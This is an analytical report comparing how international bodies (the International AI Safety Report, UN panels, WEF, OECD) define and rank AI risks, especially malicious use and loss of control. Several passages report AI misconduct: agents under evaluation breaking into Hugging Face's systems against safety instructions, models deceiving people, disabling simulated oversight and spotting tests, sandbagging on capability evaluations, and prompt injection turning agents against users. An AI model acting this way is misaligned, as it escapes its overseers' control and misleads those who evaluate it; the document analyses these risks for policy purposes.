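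The second topic is influence and manipulation. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, in contrast to rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about where to draw the line, so the section includes some persuasion that may do good, such as a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories. It also covers people who become dependent on AI companions, and models that flatter users because flattery earned good ratings in training. These cases need not involve intent to harm, so some of the seven pages on manipulation do not concern malicious use.

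The third topic is cyberattacks. The section describes the stages of an attack, from choosing a target, to finding and exploiting a software flaw, to stealing or destroying data, and discusses where AI can help. The fourth topic, biological and chemical weapons, covers both chatbots and specialised models that design proteins or other molecules. The report has no section on nuclear and radiological weapons, which the EU's code of practice includes.

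Malfunctions cover loss of control and ordinary unreliability, such as invented legal precedents and faulty code. Systemic risks cover disrupted labour markets and threats to human autonomy, such as a decline in critical thinking among people who rely too much on AI.

Some cases belong in two categories. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database. When an AI agent, a system that can act with little human supervision, reads them, they may turn it against its user. The attacker is malicious, but the agent has also malfunctioned. Bengio and colleagues sensibly discuss the problem under both headings, so counts of pages or incidents by category are likely to include some cases twice.

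### Looking for a ranking

The International AI Safety Report does not rank its eight topics, and their page counts and order suggest different rankings. As a category, malicious use has twice as many pages as malfunctions, but the longest single topic is loss of control, with eight pages. Manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and human autonomy have seven each. Criminal content comes first but has only five.

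A summary near the front gives a different order of malicious uses. It lists seven notable developments since the first edition, and the only two about malicious use concern biological weapons and cyberattacks. It doesn't mention fraud or manipulation. The summary covers only changes, though, so it would leave out a serious danger that had stayed the same.

The International AI Safety Report uses its gravest wording for loss of control, and its wording is the most useful guide to how severe it judges each harm could be. The section on biological weapons gives no estimate of deaths, but it describes several developers adding safeguards before they had proof of danger. Companies did not need a similar warning about fraud because people were already being defrauded.

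Together, these clues suggest that the International AI Safety Report treats biological weapons and cyberattacks as more serious than fraud and manipulation. It sets loss of control somewhat apart, as the danger with the worst possible outcome and the least agreement about whether it can happen. This ranking is an inference, and the order of the sections gives it little support. The four malicious uses are ordered roughly from harm to individuals to harm on a mass scale, but that may just be a convenient way to arrange a chapter.

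### How the report grades its evidence

The second edition has no numerical scale for the strength of evidence. Readers have to judge it from phrases such as "well-documented", "in experimental settings" and "remains uncertain". Each phrase has to be read with the claim it describes, and the strength of evidence varies between claims within each topic.

| Topic | Better supported | Less certain |
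|---|---|---|
| Criminal content | Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and sexual images | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Influence and manipulation | AI-generated content changes people's beliefs in experiments | How well it works outside the laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations | Whether attacks have become more frequent or severe because of it |
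| Biological and chemical weapons | Models match experts on many tests of relevant knowledge | How much this helps someone to produce a weapon |
| Loss of control | Models have deceived people and disabled simulated oversight in experiments | Whether future systems will have the ability, the tendency and the opportunity to escape control |

For all five, claims about what AI can do or what people have done with it are much better supported than claims about the consequences for society. A headline about "strong evidence" of AI in cyberattacks is therefore correct but easy to misread, because attackers can use AI without doing more damage than before.

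The section on cyberattacks has the most systematic method. For each type of threat, Bengio and colleagues ask whether it grew between 2024 and 2025, whether AI use has been confirmed in real operations, and whether AI probably contributed to the trend. They judge that AI very likely contributed to the trends in phishing and deepfakes, but that its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited, even though ransomware and similar attacks rose sharply. Reported attacks can also rise because defenders get better at noticing them.

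Each section on malicious use also describes gaps in the evidence. For fraud, the missing information is mostly statistical, and better reporting would supply much of it. Realistic experiments on manipulation might require researchers to deceive people about things that matter to them, which raises ethical problems. Tests of hacking ability can overstate what a model can do if the answers were in its training data, or understate it if the testers did not know how to get its best performance.

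The gap is hardest to close for biological and chemical weapons. A realistic study of whether AI helps people make a weapon might break national security laws or international treaties, and publishing the results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments keep much of the relevant information secret, and testers sometimes withhold their results. More time and money would help but would not remove these obstacles.

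Many of the report's citation numbers have an asterisk. Documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about their own models are marked this way, so the asterisk roughly indicates which sources come from industry. All four references for the statement that state-linked groups are using AI to improve their cyber capabilities have one. So does the reference for a study in which AI substantially helped people with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. That reference is an Anthropic document, which the report also cites for the release of Claude Opus 4. The reference for a test in which an OpenAI model beat 94% of specialists at solving virology laboratory problems has no asterisk.

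AI companies can see how attackers use their models, which outsiders usually cannot. But a company's account could be biased in either direction, because it might exaggerate a threat that makes its model look powerful or play down one that could bring regulation.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report is meant to help governments with an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

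Both halves of this are true, but they don't amount to a case for acting or for waiting. Much depends on whether a government can undo what it has done. Suppose, in an invented example, that a safeguard costs $10 million a year and completely prevents a disaster that would cost $50 billion. Experts are evenly split over whether the yearly chance of the disaster is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The expected loss without the safeguard is then either $50 million a year or $0.5 million, which averages about $25 million. A study would settle the question in one year. Over 20 years, the government could expect these costs:

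| Policy | Expected cost over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguard now, and repeal it if the study finds the lower risk | $110 million |
| Wait for the study, and adopt the safeguard only if it finds the higher risk | $125 million |
| Adopt the safeguard now, with no possibility of repeal | $200 million |

Early action is the best option if the government can reverse it, and otherwise the worst. The warning about entrenchment is therefore a good argument for expiry dates and scheduled reviews, but a poor argument for doing nothing. Many measures also fall between regulating and waiting. Incident reporting, for example, produces the missing evidence, and rules that take effect only when a model reaches a certain capability impose less of a burden if no model reaches it. Bengio and colleagues discuss both kinds of measure in their chapter on managing risk, so they do not treat acting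 early and waiting as the only choices.

The example also assumes that the study will happen. If the law or the danger of publishing made it impossible, a government that kept waiting could expect to lose about $505 million over the 20 years, more than twice the cost of the permanent safeguard. Biological weapons are closer to this case than fraud is, because the first conclusive evidence could be an attack, whereas waiting a year or two should produce better figures on fraud. This does not show that a particular safeguard is worth its price, because the result also depends on the probability of an attack, which the example assumes without justification.

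Some risks are hard to address even when the evidence is strong. The International AI Safety Report presents robust evidence that attackers use AI for hacking. But hacking ability is dual use, so restricting it can also hamper defenders, and more research would not remove that conflict.

Bengio and colleagues chose to focus on emerging risks because the dilemma is most acute "where scientific understanding is thinnest". This is a reasonable use of experts' time, but it means that the topics are not a representative sample of the harms AI can do. Because the second edition leaves better-understood harms to others, it can make the case against AI seem to rest more on conjecture than it does.

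A later version of the argument leans more towards action. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a press release from the new UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs. The panel warned in July 2026 that governments might get clear evidence only once they could no longer use it. The panel may have discussed the danger of acting too early elsewhere, but that sentence omits it, which turns the dilemma into an argument for precaution.

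### How the findings have aged

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. They wrote that loss of control requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability harmfully, and is deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. The worrying behaviour they described came mainly from laboratory experiments. They also wrote that no one had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out an entire cyberattack without human help.

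That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the breach in its first thematic brief. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are close to the three conditions he and his colleagues had listed in February.

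The February finding has held up poorly in one respect, because it encouraged readers to think of loss of control as a problem for future systems. But the *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition than the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The report adds that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face breach was stopped, so it does not meet the report's definition. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control either, but it warned that stopping this breach did not guarantee that more capable agents could be stopped.

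The breach is also difficult to place in the report's three categories. If a criminal had ordered the agents to break in, it would have been a cyberattack and therefore malicious use. The panel was instead concerned that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly violate safety instructions, which would make the breach a malfunction. The victim needs much the same defences in both cases, but catching criminals would not fix a problem caused by training.

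## The United Nations: the 2024 advisory body and the 2026 scientific panel

The scientific panel that examined the Hugging Face breach exists partly because an earlier UN group, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, asked for one. The advisory body began work in October 2023 with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society, all serving in a personal capacity. Its final report was the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisory body recommended new institutions and was free to discuss war, whereas the scientific panel assesses evidence without making recommendations and cannot cover military AI, which limits what it can conclude about weapons.

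### Sorting risks by who gets hurt

The advisory body's members thought drawing up a complete and permanent list of AI risks was "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change too fast. They preferred to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable. They sorted the answers under four headings: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment.

This scheme has no separate heading for malicious use. Terrorism, organised crime and deepfakes come under politics and society, and threats to critical infrastructure come under the economy. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems come under the heading for individuals, in a list of influences on people's health and safety that also includes loneliness and access to health care.

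Classifying risks by who is vulnerable makes sense for some harms. A government that treats a sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl mainly as a harm to children will consider schools, app stores and help for the victim as well as the police. The advisory body used children as its example and proposed child impact assessments for AI systems. The scheme is much less helpful for a contagious pathogen, because nearly everyone is vulnerable to it. The useful questions there are who might make the pathogen and what help they would need.

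### What 348 experts feared

The advisory body also commissioned a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which ran from 13 to 25 May 2024 and drew answers from 348 experts in 68 countries. The experts rated how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months", on a five-point scale from "not concerned" to "very concerned". The table lists the six harms that worried them most and the two that worried them least.

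| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation and impersonation | 78% | 51% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 46% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% | 48% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors, such as crime and terrorism | 72% | 42% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% | 38% |
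| States' use of AI against individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% | 33% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 16% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 11% |

Information integrity ranks first on both measures, but the order below it could easily change. Second and fourth place differ by about ten people, and inequality ranks above armed conflict if only "very concerned" responses are counted.

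The experts were also answering a question about change over 18 months, ending in November 2025. Someone who believed that fraud was already rampant and would stay that way could truthfully answer "not concerned", as could someone who expected an engineered pandemic in 2030. The short period probably explains part of the low score for unintended autonomous actions, which included loss of human control, because many people who feared that outcome expected it from later systems. However, one in six of those who were very concerned about unintended harms mentioned AI agents as a likely source of surprises by 2025.

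The survey has no single rank for malicious use because it divides deliberate harm by who does it. Two items cover states, one covers non-state actors, and another covers companies that harm their customers. Information integrity includes both deliberate lies and errors spread in good faith. The non-state item covers both voice-cloning scammers and terrorists seeking a pathogen, so a high score could come entirely from concern about scammers.

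The organisers kept inviting people from under-represented regions while the survey was running, and just under half of the respondents were nationals of countries outside the UN's Western group. The sample was not random, because the invitations started from the networks of the advisory body and the UN's technology envoy. About three quarters of the respondents claimed expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI, and a little over a third in training or developing it. The published categories don't show how many knew anything about pathogens or organised crime. The results are good evidence of what people in AI governance were worried about in the spring of 2024, but weaker evidence about weapons.

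### From the advisory body to the panel

The advisory body found that 118 countries, 48 of them in Africa, had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including those at Bletchley and Seoul. It recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both open to the whole world.

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, as the news site Onmanorama (2026) reported, through resolution 79/325. It appointed 40 experts for three years, and they first met in March 2026. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, chair the panel jointly. The members include citizens of the United States, Russia and Iran, none of which is listed as having nominated an adviser for the *International AI Safety Report*. Members don't speak for their governments, so their presence shows only that scientists from those countries are willing to sign the panel's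 text.

The panel released its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July 2026. The panel had been at work for about three months, and Ressa said that the writing took about half that time. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript of the launch briefing on the United Nations website. She explained that forty scientists who have to agree don't drift towards the most alarming claim.

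That account of how committees work is plausible, but the document does not fully support it. The members affirmed a broad consensus, but according to the disclaimer none of them has to endorse every point, so some may have wanted a particular sentence to be weaker. Members can also negotiate away reassuring findings as easily as alarming ones.

The report is not an independent check on the *International AI Safety Report* either. Bengio contributed to both, and the panel cites the earlier report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. Agreement between them is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than a single assessment, but clearly weaker than two independent ones.

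The panel's full text is more balanced on that dilemma than its press release suggested, because it also mentions the danger of deciding with too little scientific grounding. Ressa said at the briefing that policy "fails when it waits for evidence, and it fails when it acts without it".

### Where malicious use appears

The panel makes its most serious statement about malicious use in the executive summary, warning that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first example is that advanced AI may allow "novice private actors" to do harm through fraud, social engineering, cyberattacks, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. The second is the lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

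The panel doesn't define "catastrophic", and its list makes it hard to guess what the members meant. An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people. Fraud ruins its victims, but it would take an extraordinary amount to bring down a country. The members may have meant that all six would be catastrophic at a sufficient scale, or only that novices could do all six and that some would be catastrophic. UN News' *'The science is here'* summarises the warning but mentions only fraud and disinformation, the two least lethal examples, and leaves out biotechnology.

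The word "novice" makes this a claim about uplift, but the panel does not estimate the size of that uplift for any of the six.

The body of the report treats the main kinds of malicious use very differently:

| Subject | Treatment in the panel's report |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A long case study on the hacking abilities of the newest models, and findings in the sections on AI agents and on security |
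| Disinformation and manipulation | A general finding that AI can erode "shared reality", a further section on democracy, and a case study on elections |
| Sexual deepfakes and abuse images | Findings under human rights and child safety |
| Fraud | Brief mentions, including one example of a scam |
| Biological and chemical weapons | One paragraph among the evidence gaps, a sentence in the cyber case study, and the rule on military uses |
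| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Absent |

Cyberattacks probably get a case study because there was a concrete example. A few months earlier, Anthropic's Mythos model had found software flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades. The members present this as a dual-use problem.

The panel's findings on information cover more than malicious use. They distinguish three effects. "Epistemic erosion" is a gradual loss of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage dishonest people gain from deepfakes because they can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. "Synthetic consensus" is mass-produced content that simulates public agreement. Synthetic consensus requires someone to set out to deceive, but epistemic erosion can happen without any deceiver, for instance if chatbots flatter their users and confirm what they already believe.

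The panel discusses biological weapons in a single paragraph, in a list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, but that the actual extent of the risk, and the conditions in which it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic, remain poorly understood. Both can be true, because making an early step easier doesn't help much if a later one stays hard. The panel doesn't cite the studies in that passage. The paragraph's heading also covers chemical weapons, but the text doesn't discuss them.

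The short treatment does not mean the members thought the danger was small, because the same list of gaps includes AI's effects on jobs and the environment, which are major subjects. The *International AI Safety Report* also found the evidence on biological and chemical weapons incomplete but still gave them seven pages, so the panel could have written more. It may have postponed a difficult subject because it had only a few months to work and 40 people to satisfy.

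The panel is more definite about safeguards. It says that developers of proprietary models, which stay on a company's servers, have the greatest ability to limit malicious use, but calls even this "currently insufficient". It says that developers of open-weight models have "almost none". It notes that companies have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, and that no outside body verifies those thresholds.

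### Two weapon programmes

The panel's mandate has a large gap. Its members explain that resolution 79/325 limits the activities of the panel and the policy dialogue to "the non-military domain", so they leave out military applications of AI and autonomous weapons. They also conclude that malicious use of chemical and biological technologies is outside the mandate "to the extent" that it concerns the military domain. This conclusion is their own interpretation, since the resolution, as they quote it, mentions only AI for military purposes.

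Two hypothetical programmes ask the same AI model to help them produce a pathogen. A sect of a dozen people runs the first in a rented laboratory, and an army runs the second in a secret military laboratory.

The sect falls within the panel's mandate because its members are the novice private actors described in the executive summary. The panel can examine how much the model helps them, whether the developer's safeguards stop them, whether they could avoid those safeguards by downloading an open-weight model, and whether a health service would notice the outbreak in time. For now it would have to answer that the risk is poorly understood because the evidence is limited, though better studies could change that.

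The army's programme falls outside the mandate however good the evidence is. The panel couldn't assess whether AI had shortened the work by years, made the programme easier to hide from inspectors, or prompted a neighbouring state to start its own. It could presumably still test how accurately the model answers questions about pathogens, since that doesn't depend on who uses it. It could also study hospitals, because patients need the same care whoever released the disease. But it couldn't examine the army's intentions, resources or likely use of the weapon.

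This matters because the two groups need different things from AI. The army already employs microbiologists, so a chatbot's advice may add little, but the army has the money and equipment to act on what it learns. The sect may learn a great deal and still fail in the laboratory. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI raises the yearly chance of a release from 1 to 3 in 10,000 for private groups and from 10 to 11 in 10,000 for military programmes. The panel could report the private increase, which is two thirds of the risk AI added. But private groups would account for only 3 of the combined total of about 14 in 10,000.

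The executive summary's emphasis on private actors is poor evidence that the panel considers them more dangerous than armies, because the panel was not free to compare the two. The 2024 survey had no such limit, and its experts put states' use of AI in armed conflict slightly ahead of malicious use by non-state actors. Other UN forums discuss military AI, but a government that reads only the panel's work will miss those risks.

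The exclusion applies to a domain, not to states, so an interior ministry's use of AI to track dissidents is within the mandate. The panel discusses governments that use AI to watch their populations. It also cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, possibly because state media had shaped the models' training data.

It is harder to say how the panel would treat cases that are partly military and partly civilian. An intelligence service with civilian staff might run the secret laboratory, the army might secretly pass its pathogen to the sect, or a contractor might work on both vaccines and weapons. The phrase "to the extent that they concern military domain" suggests that the panel would divide such a case and assess only the civilian part. This would be awkward in the case of the army and the sect, because the danger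 comes from the transfer between them.

The mandate doesn't fully explain why the panel treats biological weapons so briefly. The sect's programme falls entirely within the mandate, yet the panel gives private groups only one paragraph.

### The countries with the fewest defences

The panel concludes that the global South (mostly poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America) is "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because it has less capacity to resist and repair the damage. This continues the advisory body's interest in who is harmed. The panel also connects poorer countries' access to AI with its dangers, which summit declarations tended to discuss separately.

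Language is one of the mechanisms. The panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with it in one of those languages. Safeguards may also be designed to detect the wrong patterns. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money. A filter designed around English emails and bank transfers could easily miss it.

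Countries that depend on foreign software must wait for someone else to fix it, and most governments lack the staff to test the strongest models themselves. The developers of the new hacking models gave selected organisations early access so they could repair their systems first. This was a reasonable precaution, but it left everyone else without the same help. Open-weight models partly reduce this dependence, because a country can adapt them to its own needs and no foreign company can switch them off. However, the panel acknowledges that users can also remove these models' safeguards.

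Some of the harm can already be measured, and the panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries in the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.

The general claim has weaker support than the examples. When the panel first says that the global South is especially vulnerable to malicious use, it cites only a dataset of stereotypes in many languages. That dataset is relevant to bias, but it is hard to see how it could show that Kenya or Bolivia would cope worse with a cyberattack. A later passage makes a similar claim with other references, and the reasoning is sensible enough without them. The panel observes that evidence about AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. If so, nobody knows very well how much malicious use the rest of the world suffers, and low reported numbers there would not be reassuring.

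### Loss of control as a separate danger

The panel discusses loss of control mainly in its findings on AI agents. It says that the risk "grows significantly" as systems get more freedom to act, and that current oversight methods cannot manage it adequately. It notes that models have deceived people and broken safety instructions in laboratory tests, and that some can recognise when they are being tested. It concludes that evaluators cannot treat good behaviour in a test as proof of good behaviour afterwards.

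The panel then describes a possible feedback loop in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. On one set of AI research tasks, agents outperformed human researchers when the work took up to two hours, but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. If the loop occurs, control could become harder faster than people learn to maintain it. The panel attributes this expectation to "some forecasters". Bengio told reporters that he was agnostic about how soon it might happen, and that progress might also stall.

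None of this requires a malicious person, and the panel treats it separately from the novice private actors. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio gave the two dangers equal standing when he said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa went further in the same release and called the risks to "our species" too high. The report does not discuss human extinction, so this was her judgement and not a finding of the panel.

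The panel identifies one overlap between the two dangers. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because it has adopted that aim itself or because a person told it to, and the evaluator would see the same low score in both cases. A dishonest company could give a model that instruction to get it past a regulator.

### The launch, Geneva and the first brief

Journalists at the launch were more interested in the lack of recommendations than in the findings. A reporter from Al Jazeera English asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. An AFP reporter said climate scientists had spent decades describing their problem to governments, and it hadn't worked. Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. If the panel made recommendations, he said, governments would treat its science as politics.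 Ressa added that leaving out recommendations made the report usable in both Washington and Beijing.

The panel does not always follow this rule. In its section on democracy, it calls a move from policing individual pieces of content to regulating the systems that spread them "the most urgent governance shift required". That is hard to read as anything but a recommendation. The panel is much more reserved on weapons, where a government might most want guidance.

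The members took the report to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told governments beforehand not to wait. Resolution 79/325 restricts the dialogue, like the report, to non-military matters, so the army's laboratory was outside the scope of both.

The panel can also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. In July it listed possible subjects, including the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance, and AI in space, courts and financial markets. The list included neither malicious use nor loss of control, although the members said it was open. After the Hugging Face breach, the first brief dealt with loss of control. A brief on private groups and biological weapons would also be within the mandate, and the panel has already identified the gap such a brief would need to fill.

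## The World Economic Forum and the OECD: ranking by expert opinion

The UN's scientific panel describes dangers without ranking them. The World Economic Forum, a Swiss organisation that brings together business and political leaders, publishes a ranking of global risks every January that includes AI alongside floods, inflation and war. Malicious use of AI contributes to several of the highest-ranked risks but has no entry of its own. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has used expert advice to produce a list of priorities that covers only AI.

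### How the Forum makes its ranking

The World Economic Forum collected responses for its 2026 report between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 and used 1,302, after removing duplicates and those completed in under two minutes. Respondents worked from a fixed list of 33 risks. For the main ranking, the Forum asked them to "estimate the likely impact (severity)" of each risk over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). In all, 1,105 people scored at least one risk, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score.

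In a separate question, respondents chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause "a material crisis on a global scale" in 2026, and the Forum counted the votes.

The Forum defines a global risk as an event or condition that could harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". It doesn't say how large a proportion is significant, so respondents had to decide whether, for example, a pandemic that killed 1% of humanity would qualify.

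Of the respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from governments and international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or Northern America, and fewer than 6% in sub-Saharan Africa. They were drawn from the Forum's own network, so they are not a random sample of experts worldwide. The published breakdown covers region, age, gender and type of organisation, but not respondents' knowledge of AI or pathogens. An expert on government debt could score the danger of biological weapons, and that score counted as much as a virologist's.

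### The 2026 ranks

Economic confrontation between states came first over two years and extreme weather came first over ten. These are the ranks of the entries closest to malicious use of AI:

| Risk, as the Forum names it | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| State-based armed conflict | 5th | 12th |
| Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |
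| Online harms | 12th | 18th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th | 5th |

Misinformation ranks high in this survey, and the UN advisory body's experts also put damage to information integrity first in 2024. AI rises from 30th to 5th between the two periods, the largest rise of any risk, and its average score increases from 3.50 to 5.28.

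Ranks can make small differences look large. In the ten-year ranking, societal polarisation came 9th with a score of 5.12, and economic confrontation came 19th with 4.57. AI ranked 14 places above economic confrontation, but their scores differed by only 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. If individual answers typically lie about 1.5 points from the average, chance could move a score by roughly 0.1 in either direction, even in a random sample of this size. The order of neighbouring risks therefore means very little, although the gap between 3.50 and 5.28 is far too wide to be due to chance.

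Respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards 10th over a ten-year horizon, ten places higher than the whole group did. Only 139 respondents were under 30, so this is only weak evidence of what younger people fear.

### Where malicious use disappears

The list has no entry for malicious use because the Forum sorts risks by what goes wrong, and rarely by whether anyone intended it. Its definition of misinformation and disinformation begins with "persistent false information (deliberate or otherwise)". The information must spread widely through media networks and make people distrust facts and authority. Neither intent nor AI is required, so the definition covers someone who sincerely believes that a vaccine is poisonous and persuades millions of followers with ordinary phone videos.

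Respondents therefore put false information in general in second place. The World Economic Forum's chapter on the subject discusses deepfakes at length but also describes changes that don't depend on them, such as the rise in the share of Americans who name social media as their main source of news, from 4% in 2015 to 34% in 2025. Respondents may have been worried about this shift, about AI or about politicians who lie, and their scores don't separate the three.

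The AI entry is defined even more broadly, as "intended or unintended negative consequences" of advances in AI for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Someone who expects AI to destroy office jobs and someone who expects a terrorist to use it to design a virus could both give it a 7. In the 2026 report's chapter on AI, the World Economic Forum discusses unemployment first, then loss of purpose, and only then weapons. The ten-year rank of 5th shows broad anxiety about AI, but it is not evidence that experts fear malicious use in particular.

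Cyber insecurity includes accidental weaknesses as well as attacks, and its definition mentions ransomware, data theft and online fraud. The entry for weapons covers accidents at laboratories, chemical plants and nuclear power stations as well as deliberate attacks. The same malicious act can often fit several entries at once:

| Malicious act using AI | Entries that could cover it, besides adverse outcomes of AI |
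|---|---|
| A faked video of an election candidate | Misinformation and disinformation |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Cyber insecurity; crime and illicit economic activity |
| Sexual deepfakes of a schoolgirl | Online harms |
| A cyberattack that shuts hospitals | Cyber insecurity; disruptions to critical infrastructure |
| Release of an engineered pathogen | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards; infectious diseases; adverse outcomes of frontier technologies; state-based armed conflict |

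The pathogen threat is spread across the most entries. The definition of infectious diseases includes releases of "man-made pathogens", that of frontier technologies includes biotechnology, and that of state-based armed conflict includes terrorism. A year earlier, the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) gave biological terrorism as an example of violence within a state, which is another entry.

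The overlap doesn't lower any entry's score in the severity ranking, because a respondent can give a high score to every entry that might include a pathogen. But in the vote for 2026, respondents had to choose one entry, so people with the same fear could easily have split their votes. Weapons and infectious diseases each got 1% of that vote. Adding the entries together would not give a total for malicious use, because each also includes accidents, ordinary crime or war.

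### What a severity score measures

"Likely impact" can mean two things. One respondent may estimate how bad a nuclear or biological attack would be if it happened, and answer 7. Another may allow for the small chance that it will happen within two years, and answer 2. The Forum tells respondents to consider the effects on populations, the economy and the environment worldwide, which seems to favour the first reading. But in the previous year's report, the Forum explained severity as "likelihood or impact", which allows both.

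The low rank of weapons suggests that many respondents allowed for likelihood. Experts thinking only about damage are unlikely to have placed biological, chemical and nuclear weapons 28th, just below infectious diseases and well below online harms. The average could also hide a split in opinion. If half of the respondents answered 7 and half answered 2, the average would be 4.5, close to the actual ten-year score, which was at most 4.57 because weapons ranked directly below economic confrontation. But respondents who all answered 4 or 5 would produce much the same average, so it does not show whether opinion was split.

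The scale also stops at 7, so a respondent who thinks that one risk could cost a trillion dollars and another could kill a billion people may have to give both the same score. Respondents gave no probabilities or death tolls that could distinguish the two. Forecasting studies that ask experts for the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic at least produce a number that others can challenge.

The World Economic Forum's 2025 report described biological terrorism and the malicious misuse of gene editing as "low-probability, high-impact" risks, while its respondents ranked weapons 23rd among risks over two years. These judgements are compatible because a risk that nearly everyone considers improbable can receive a low average score and still be among the worst things that could happen.

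Despite these faults, the survey is a reasonable guide to what influential people may be willing to fund. The World Economic Forum's managing director writes in the preface that the report "does not offer predictions".

### Why AI came 30th

The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low rank among risks over the next two years. Respondents may see AI's risks as "still relatively distant" or as part of "other more current risks", such as armed conflict and misinformation.

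The second explanation fits another part of the survey. When the Forum asked which risks trigger which others, misinformation and cyber insecurity were among those most closely linked to AI. Someone who had just scored misinformation at 6 with deepfakes in mind might well have thought the AI entry covered only the remaining risks. But the entries overlap just as much over ten years, when AI came 5th. Overlap alone can't explain why the same people scored AI low for one period and high for the other, so timing probably explains most of the difference.

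AI came 8th in the vote for 2026, far above its place in the two-year ranking, which seems inconsistent with the view that its dangers are distant. The likely reason is that the two rankings are calculated differently. The vote counts only first choices, and these were spread over 33 risks, so 4% of the vote, or about 50 people, was enough to put AI 8th. The two-year ranking averages the answers of more than a thousand people, so a very worried minority barely affects it. The results are compatible if most respondents expected little harm from AI by 2028 and a few expected a crisis almost at once.

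In a separate survey between March and June 2025, the World Economic Forum asked over 11,000 executives in 116 economies to name the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI was among the top five in 20 countries and came first in three, including Germany. Misinformation came first in four. The global survey ranked AI 30th over the same two years, but its respondents were scoring global threats rather than national ones, and a German manufacturer who chose AI may have been thinking of foreign competitors.

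OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about ten months after the global survey closed. That was well within the two-year period, which weakens the idea that harm from AI is distant. It doesn't show that the respondents were wrong about severity, though, because a break-in at one company falls far short of harming a significant proportion of the world's population or economy.

### Three years of rankings

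AI's rank has hardly changed and misinformation has stayed near the top, while the rank of weapons has changed more. The 2024 ranks come from the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024).

| Risk | Two years: 2024 | Two years: 2025 | Two years: 2026 | Ten years: 2024 | Ten years: 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 4th |
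| Cyber insecurity | 4th | 5th | 6th | 8th | 8th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 31st | 23rd | 28th | 26th | 20th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29th | 31st | 30th | 6th | 5th |

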